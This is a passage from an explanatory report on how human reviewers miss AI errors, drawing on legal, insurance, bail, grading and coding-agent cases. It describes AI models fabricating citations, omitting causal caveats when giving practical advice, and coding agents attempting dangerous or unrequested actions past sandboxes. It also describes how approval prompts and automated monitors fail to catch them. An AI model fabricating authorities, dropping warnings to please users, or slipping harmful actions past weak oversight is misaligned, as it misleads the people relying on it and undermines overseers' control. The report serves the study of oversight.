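An invented case is one of the easier AI errors to catch. If a model cites a real case for a point the decision does not support, the citation will seem sound to a lawyer who only looks up the name. The lawyer has to read the decision to discover the mistake. Better models could leave reviewers with fewer errors, but a larger share of them could be this hard to catch.

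### Errors under a judge's or a consultant's name

Judges, who are supposed to catch such errors, have also issued orders containing them. In Mississippi, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that cited a non-existent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, and contained invented extracts from the law and statements from fictitious people. The court explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have been released, but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026, the appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and gave the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Dechert also reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two non-existent cases.

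In a Georgia case, Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the users of AI. The state's Supreme Court found two invented and two misrepresented authorities, and vacated the trial court's order. In Québec, an arbitrator's entire award was set aside because it relied on authorities that did not exist. By the time an error appears in a ruling, it has passed the point where a court would normally have caught it.

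The best-known consulting case is a report Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a nonexistent book on a subject outside her field. He also found other false references and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

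The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay part of its fee. A revised report omitted the false quotation and references and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Deloitte acknowledged that some references were wrong, but did not answer when reporters asked whether AI had produced them. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

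The invented references probably came from AI, but the public account does not include who checked the report or how. Reviewers at Deloitte might have read the argument closely without checking the footnotes. The department also missed the problem and published the report. Rudge caught the false book title because he knew the professor's work. This fits the clinical evidence that people resist wrong output best when they already know the answer.

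### A denial in about a second

The dispute over the American health insurer Cigna is about whether its doctors reviewed claims at all. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If the claim's diagnosis is not among them, a Cigna doctor can sign the denial.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through this process over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed claims in batches, so the average suggests that nobody opened most of the files.

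Cigna disputes this account. It told reporters that PxDx was a simple sorting process for routine procedures, ran after patients had been treated, and did not deny them care. In its court reply, Cigna (2025) denies both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

The plaintiffs in a California class action say that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims at a time "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). They argue that their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. One of them, Randall Rentsch, says he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna had used PxDx (Judge Dale Drozd, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

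That order, from March 2025, let part of the case continue. Courthouse News reports that the judge rejected the idea that the plan could require a medical director only to "push the button". He therefore allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let some plaintiffs proceed under California's unfair competition law. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves but let the plaintiffs amend them.

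The judge in the Cigna claim denial lawsuit ruled on a motion to dismiss, which mainly tests whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* mistakenly calls the order a partial summary judgment, which would suggest that he had weighed the evidence.

The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify the class, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

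If the plaintiffs prove their account, they will have shown that doctors signed decisions they had not made. How many of the denials were wrong would still be unknown, because a simple matching rule can be right most of the time. The case would also not be strong evidence of automation bias, because the fault may lie in how the company designed the work, as with the loan officer who has forty seconds per file.

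### When judges go their own way

Kentucky is a counterexample, although its tool was a points-based risk score rather than modern AI. A 2011 state law required judges to consider the score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the law made release without payment the default, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to examine a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law significantly changed how judges set bail at first, but it increased releases only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat. Judges continued to receive the scores, so having a score did not ensure that it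 kept influencing their decisions.

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the recommended default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Differences between counties also mattered, because judges in whiter counties responded more to the new rule. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends, but she measured the overall gap, which can stay the same even when judges treat similar defendants differently.

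Neither study can be used to determine how many overrides were mistakes, because a judge may know something about the defendant that the score leaves out, and no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But if judges override the score more often for one group than for comparable people in another, the overrides become a new source of unfairness. In the bank, the equivalent would be officers who reverse most mistaken refusals of seasonal workers but let them stand for those with foreign names, a pattern that the total number of overrides might not reveal.

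### Selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this pattern in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They call it selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

In the first experiment, 605 participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. Its participants were also more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, and equally so whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert.

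Only the third experiment involved civil servants, 1,345 of them. They too showed no extra deference to the algorithm, but they also showed no selective adherence. Reports of the research sometimes attribute the stereotype result to civil servants, but it comes from the second experiment.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made the officials more cautious. Shortly before the experiment, the public learned that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The effect could also be weaker among officials generally, or the second result could have been due to chance.

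Here, "no automation bias" means only that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human adviser's. The researchers would also have found no automation bias if participants had followed bad advice from both equally often, which would still be a problem for a bank or benefits office.

A single decision also cannot show what happens after months of use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article on public offices, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments but gives no figures. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and were worse at noticing even obvious errors when those systems later gave wrong guidance. In Kentucky, by contrast, the tool's influence faded with time. One difference is that the judges could return to long-standing habits, which someone learning a task with an AI system does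 not have.

### The same mark with a different label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also compared a machine adviser with a human one, and did find a difference. They randomly assigned 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to one of four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in her own subject and a suggested mark of five out of ten from either "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system".

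The suggested mark was always wrong. The student deserved an eight in the harsh version, with four of five answers right, and a two in the lenient version, with one right. Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark without expert knowledge. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference |
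|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points | 0.30 points, statistically significant |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 points | 1.82 points | −0.12 points, not significant |

When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers' final grades were further from the fair grade if they thought an AI had suggested it. Goulas and colleagues report that the distance was 22 per cent larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.39. The unadjusted averages differ in the same direction, but by only 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. Since only the label naming the source differed, it is the likely cause.

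Monash University's title, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad for the result, because the label made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too generous.

Teachers' marks stayed well away from the fair mark under both labels, which is arguably more worrying than the difference between the labels. The suggestion was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had made it still ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 points in the lenient one, even with the answer key on the page. Some may have disagreed that four right answers deserve exactly an eight, and no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion. But telling reviewers that a person had produced the output would have removed only a small part of the error.

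The generous marks also stayed further from the fair grade than the harsh ones. Perhaps teachers dislike taking marks away from students. A grading office that worries only about unfairly low marks from its AI could overlook unfairly high ones, which matter to everyone competing with those students for a place.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its main result. It attributes most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but it also reports that they rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both versions. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive because they asked for the ratings after the teachers had chosen their marks.

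The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who considered themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups because some estimates overlap. Still, the result gives an organisation no reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers.

### Why professions differ

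The professions differ partly in how often anyone discovers that a review has failed. A lawyer has an opponent who gains from exposing a false citation, and a judge who may write a public decision about it. Cigna's patients had nobody in a similar role working on their behalf, and Rentsch says he did not know there was a process to challenge. The long list of legal incidents therefore does not show that lawyers are worse reviewers than insurers, teachers or officials.

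These examples also differ in what the reviewer has to do to catch a mistake. The Flycatcher lawyer only had to look up the cases. The Greek teachers had the evidence in front of them but corrected only part of the error. A judge deciding on bail has no correct answer to check against, and neither does her supervisor, so a reminder to check would not give her a way to learn that she was wrong.

Oversight can also fail among people whose job is to find errors. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) reports on teams that verified published research. Teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over those without it and detected fewer major errors.

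Finally, some professionals already hold stronger views than others. Kentucky's judges had set bail for years before they were given the score, and many of them soon went back to doing it their way. That independence would protect defendants from a bad score, but it also denied some of them a release that a good score recommended. An employer that checks its reviewers' overrides against known answers should do so separately for each group of people the reviewers might treat differently.

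## What happens to review when AI agents write code and take actions?

An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. People who oversee agents have more to check than people who review single recommendations, and often less time to do it. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where companies adopted agents first. In one software company whose developers doubled their output with AI, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

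Suppose the boat repairer's bank replaces its credit model with an agent. The agent downloads her bank statements, but only those from October to March, when she earns almost nothing. It then adds up her income, looks up the lending rules and drafts a refusal. It makes no new mistakes in these later steps, and the loan officer receives a tidy summary that gives low income as the reason for the refusal. To catch the error, the officer has to go back to the first step and notice that the statements from April to September are missing.

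### From one recommendation to hundreds of steps

AI agents first increase the number of decisions that people have to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. The agent does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its commands can reach. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox. Under the manual setting, the agent would have stopped each time to wait for a person's approval.

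Overseers also have more to read for each decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its output. This material arrives faster than anyone can read it, and the agent's summary can leave out a failure. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve.

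The loan officer can review a recommendation before anything happens, but an agent with enough permissions can delete a file or send a letter before she has looked. The draft European standard on oversight has a heading for cases in which nobody could intervene in time. Such cases may be uncommon so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible. The figure is rough because the company had its AI model, Claude, classify the actions from limited context.

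Claude also judged that a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Still, people seem to be less involved in complex work, which is the hardest to check afterwards.

### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how AI-written code affects review. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

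Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied each user's output by about 1.46 by the end of the period.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled, and automated reviewers took over much of the work.

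| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from roughly 44 to 31 per cent. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a small, correct change may need none. But the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers' capacity for careful review stayed fixed as the amount of code grew.

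Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. For the same author, month and size of change, they were about as likely to review pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written as other pull requests, and they wrote about 9 per cent more comments on the labelled ones. The labelled pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. The problem was the total volume of changes, and late in the study the company began to let some through on automated approval alone.

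### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the codebase than to add a feature there.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. By the end, the company was using AI for about 90 per cent of its pull requests. If a lot of that code had plainly not worked, developers would have had to reject or undo much more of it.

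Merge and revert rates are weak evidence of whether reviewers still catch errors. The merge rate records the reviewers' own decisions, so it would be highest if they approved everything. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of patching it. Neither rate reflects security flaws that nobody has found yet, or code that works but will be very hard to maintain. He et al. make much the same points and do not rule out hidden quality problems.

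The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays flat. If a company reverts 2 per cent of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100, its monthly reverts rise from 20 to 62. In the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer grew an estimated 1.4 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Several explanations fit these figures. The AI may write better code than the developers did, or the automated reviewers may catch what people now miss. Human review at the company may never have caught many faults, or faults may be accumulating where nobody has looked. To choose between these explanations, the company would need to know how many errors there were before review and how many remained afterwards. The hospital learned this about its X-ray readings when specialists re-read the X-rays.

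### Less review elsewhere, but not everywhere

Other studies of pull requests found more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the repositories of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate barely changed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it.

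Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to 40 per cent. Some of these people were evidently working without much review before they had agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people worked without AI, core members' pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny. Contributors with little ownership know the code least, so review would be most useful for their pull requests.

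*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than those written by people. They were also merged faster on average, possibly because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined tasks. The extra comments could mean that reviewers read the code more closely or that they found more problems in it.

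### Approving every step, or watching

Pull requests come at the end of a piece of work, but many products also ask users to approve individual actions while the agent is working. Users tend to do this less as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40 per cent.

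Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The high approval rate could reflect declining vigilance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention.

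The other reading is that experienced users oversee the agent differently. They interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops.) Anthropic takes this to mean that new users rarely need to step in because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it actively and stop it when something goes wrong. But it concedes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

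Users' reasons for interrupting the agent weaken Anthropic's reading a little. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had got what they needed. Interruptions like these show that someone is steering the agent, but not that they would notice a harmful action among several hundred harmless ones.

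A high approval rate is also weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI has a second AI agent that can review Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, and it approves about 99 per cent of them even though it cannot get tired. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they can say no when a decision seems worth their time.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 testers who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

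The error was planted, so the test measures detection and not just agreement. But the testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them, and they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Anthropic does not mention randomising when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who already approved prompts quickly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative.

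Still, the setting would have to make a large difference to explain a figure as low as 13.6 per cent. Step-by-step approval probably protected users less than it appeared to, and an experienced user who gives it up may not lose much. These studies don't show whether the monitoring that replaces it catches more dangerous actions, because nobody planted one for users who were monitoring.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action an AI agent takes. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the test supports it fairly well. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require such approval.

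### Did Amazon make senior engineers sign off?

A company can also respond to agents by adding a more senior reviewer. The best-known example, from Amazon, is disputed. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times obtained an internal email and briefing. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

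Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and said in its published reply that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. A follow-up by Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding the cause, or someone may have corrected a mistake.

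Amazon does confirm that it introduced a different rule, mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems, after an earlier interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. This makes peer review a better precedent for other organisations to cite than the senior sign-off.

A sign-off rule that covers only AI-written changes could also miss AI errors that reach a live site through a person's own actions. Amazon says that an engineer in the shopping-site incident followed wrong advice, which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. If so, such a rule would not have applied.

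### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight of an agent takes alertness, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, and an agent takes that work away. The overseer becomes worse at noticing errors just as the agent takes on tasks where errors matter more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

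Careless review may also reinforce itself through training. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Those summaries would make the next overseer even less careful.

The position paper has no new data, so its argument depends on the studies it cites, only some of which concern agents. One of these found that experienced developers who oversaw coding agents took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' own accounts of boredom and of feeling distant from code they had to review.

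Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from settings other than the oversight of AI agents. One study measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Other studies concern chatbots that flatter their users or, like Bainbridge's, older automation. These studies give reasons to expect skill loss in people who oversee agents, but letting a chatbot write an essay does not involve overseeing anything.

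Anthropic's test and the developers' accounts support the claim that people pay less attention during a long session with an agent. There is much less evidence that months of overseeing agents leave people less able to oversee them, even when they are rested and trying. To test that, a researcher would have to measure the same overseers' unaided skill before and after, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study of agents.

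The software company's experience doesn't settle the matter either. Reviewers there commented on a smaller share of changes, but they also had twice as many to review, so a lack of time could explain the drop even if they lost no skill.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This is harder, which makes adaptation less likely, but it does not show that people are getting worse. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, and the paper labels it "potential".

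### When another model does the reviewing

If people approve nearly everything, a company may prefer to have a model check actions instead. Since August 2026, for example, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions it classifies as risky. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers.

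The testers caught only six commands that the automated check let through. If every command had needed approval from both, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6 per cent. That is hardly better than the check alone, so a person who approves everything adds very little as a second safeguard.

The software developer Simon Willison points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through malicious content. OpenAI's reviewing agent denied 90.3 per cent of test actions in which Codex did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for, but Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes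 to live systems.

A model can also rely too much on another tool. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with models that check code for security flaws. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Along with the code, the models received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

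Some notes were false assurances, which described a safety check as present when it was missing from the code. Others were false alarms, which described the check as missing when the repair had added it. Liu and Gao compared each kind with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of false information from the effect of having notes at all.

False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for the most closely studied model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A model that reads that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it, but has less reason to look if it reads that the check is there. The models had the code in both cases, much as the students who followed Skitka's automated aid had gauges that contradicted it.

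Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. They had more success having the model check each note in a separate step, then showing it the notes that had failed. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

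The study is a preprint, and its models judged single functions in isolation, whereas a reviewer of a real pull request can also look at the surrounding code and run tests. Its false notes were deliberately made up, so the results don't measure how often a real analyser would mislead a model. They are still relevant to a company that replaces its human reviewers with a model and gives it reports from other tools. The model is most likely to accept a "no problems found" report unchecked, and if the company has also stopped reading the code, nobody else will check it.

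## Why do trained professionals accept a wrong output?

Professionals who accept a wrong output are often careful and well trained. But they pay less attention to a system that is usually right, they start from its answer and adjust too little, and they may have little to gain from checking. Direct evidence from professionals supports the first two explanations, while the third is largely theoretical. Claims about confident wording and "cognitive surrender" rest mainly on tests of AI models and volunteers. Studies disagree on whether professionals lose the skill to work without AI.

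### Attention goes to other work

People who monitor a reliable system while doing other work tend to give their attention to the other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, call this automation complacency. Their review of earlier experiments found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

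A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations also has to answer the phone and reply to customers. The recommendations already look finished, and checking one changes nothing if it is correct. Because answering a call solves somebody's problem, she will gradually spend more time on calls and less on checking, without ever deciding to stop.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention also explains part of automation bias. Even an officer who opens the bank statements may be thinking about something else and not notice that they contradict the model.

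Rare errors make this worse because they give the officer little reason to keep looking. Suppose she checks 100 files and would notice any mistake. If the model is wrong on 2 per cent of files, there is a 13 per cent chance that she finds nothing. If it is wrong on 0.2 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent, and she could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't make mistakes. In the experiments in the review, people also monitored less well as automation became more reliable.

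A better model can leave fewer errors in a bank's files even if the bank's officers catch a smaller share of them. If the model makes 20 errors in 1,000 files and officers miss 30 per cent, six get through. If an improved model makes only two errors in the same number of files and officers miss 60 per cent, about one gets through.

Some of the evidence comes from professionals doing their own work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on AI that looks for polyps (growths in the bowel). Viewers' eyes moved less when the AI was on. They may have been relying on the AI to do the searching, but its markings could also have led them to the right place sooner.

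Too little work can also be a problem. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload, so someone who has been watching a quiet screen has less attention to give when something happens. This is a theory, but it gives reason to doubt that a bank could solve the problem by relieving an officer of everything except monitoring.

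### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring can mislead a reviewer who is paying full attention. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

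An AI system's answer normally carries some information, so a reviewer should usually adjust her own judgement towards it. Anchoring is a bias only if she adjusts further than the quality of the answer justifies. The pathologists who estimated tumour percentages gave less weight to worse predictions, but they still gave some weight to predictions that were badly wrong.

The Greek teachers' marks stayed too close to the suggested mark of five, whether it was labelled as coming from a colleague or an algorithm. Anchoring explains this better than a special trust in machines does.

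A written recommendation can have a similar effect by changing what the reviewer looks for. If the loan officer first reads "refuse: unstable income", she may open the bank statements to see whether the income is unstable, and the winter months without income will confirm that it is. A colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation might check how much the boat repairer earns each year and notice that the total hardly changes. But the direct evidence from professionals concerns numbers, such as percentages and marks, so applying it to written reasons is an extrapolation.

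### Fluent and confident wording

A language model's advice usually comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible. The model also writes in much the same tone about every subject, whereas a human colleague often sounds unsure when she is unsure. Okumura (2026) argues in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that, as a result, people have few ways to judge the advice unless they have a procedure for verifying it.

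Okumura tested how much a model's caution depends on how it is prompted, using four 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and six scenarios about organisations adopting generative AI. Each scenario contained a correlation too weak to show causation. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models included this warning in 91.7 to 100 per cent of cases. When prompted for practical advice about the same figures, they included it in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent. Among responses to practical prompts for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one in 200 included it.

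A single follow-up message asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships brought the caution back in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases. The models could therefore recognise the weakness in the evidence, but mostly didn't mention it when the user was about to act on that evidence. A manager can therefore infer little about the strength of the evidence from a lack of caveats.

Okumura tested models, so the results don't show whether people accept more wrong advice because of its wording. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. Neither experiment isolates the effect of confident wording,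 which would require giving professionals the same wrong advice in a hesitant version and a confident one.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces a person's own reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator.

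The three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

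| | No AI available | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Questions on which participants consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| AI's answer followed, if consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Participants with access to the AI were also more confident than those without it (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3), although the AI was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

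The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the AI misled people. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so many of those who "followed" the AI would have made the mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. That drop of 14 percentage points is an average over all the questions where a wrong AI answer was available, but participants consulted the AI on only about half of them. If the AI affected accuracy only when it was consulted, the drop on those questions was about 27 points.

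In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle. They got fewer answers right, but they were no more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (72.3 per cent with the limit, compared with 74.6 per cent without it).

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested motivation. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while the other group rejected 20.0 per cent. The paid group was also slightly more likely to accept the AI's correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because this group got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

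Shaw and Nave think it matters that surrender persisted even then. But each participant answered only a handful of questions with the AI, so they had little time to learn from feedback that it was unreliable. The behaviour is also consistent with ordinary trust in a source that people have found useful before. The researchers infer surrender from participants' answers, so they cannot distinguish someone who thought hard and was persuaded by the AI's explanation from someone who did not think at all.

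Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone managing people. That may be true, but the participants were volunteers solving puzzles for small sums, with no professional knowledge to use and no client who could be harmed. The experiments are good evidence that confident wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would be alone, but they don't measure how often radiologists or loan officers accept such advice.

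### When checking does not pay

Suppose the loan officer is fully alert and knows that the model sometimes errs. She may still gain nothing by checking it. A check is worth her while if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss to her if the error gets through, and c is the cost to her of checking.

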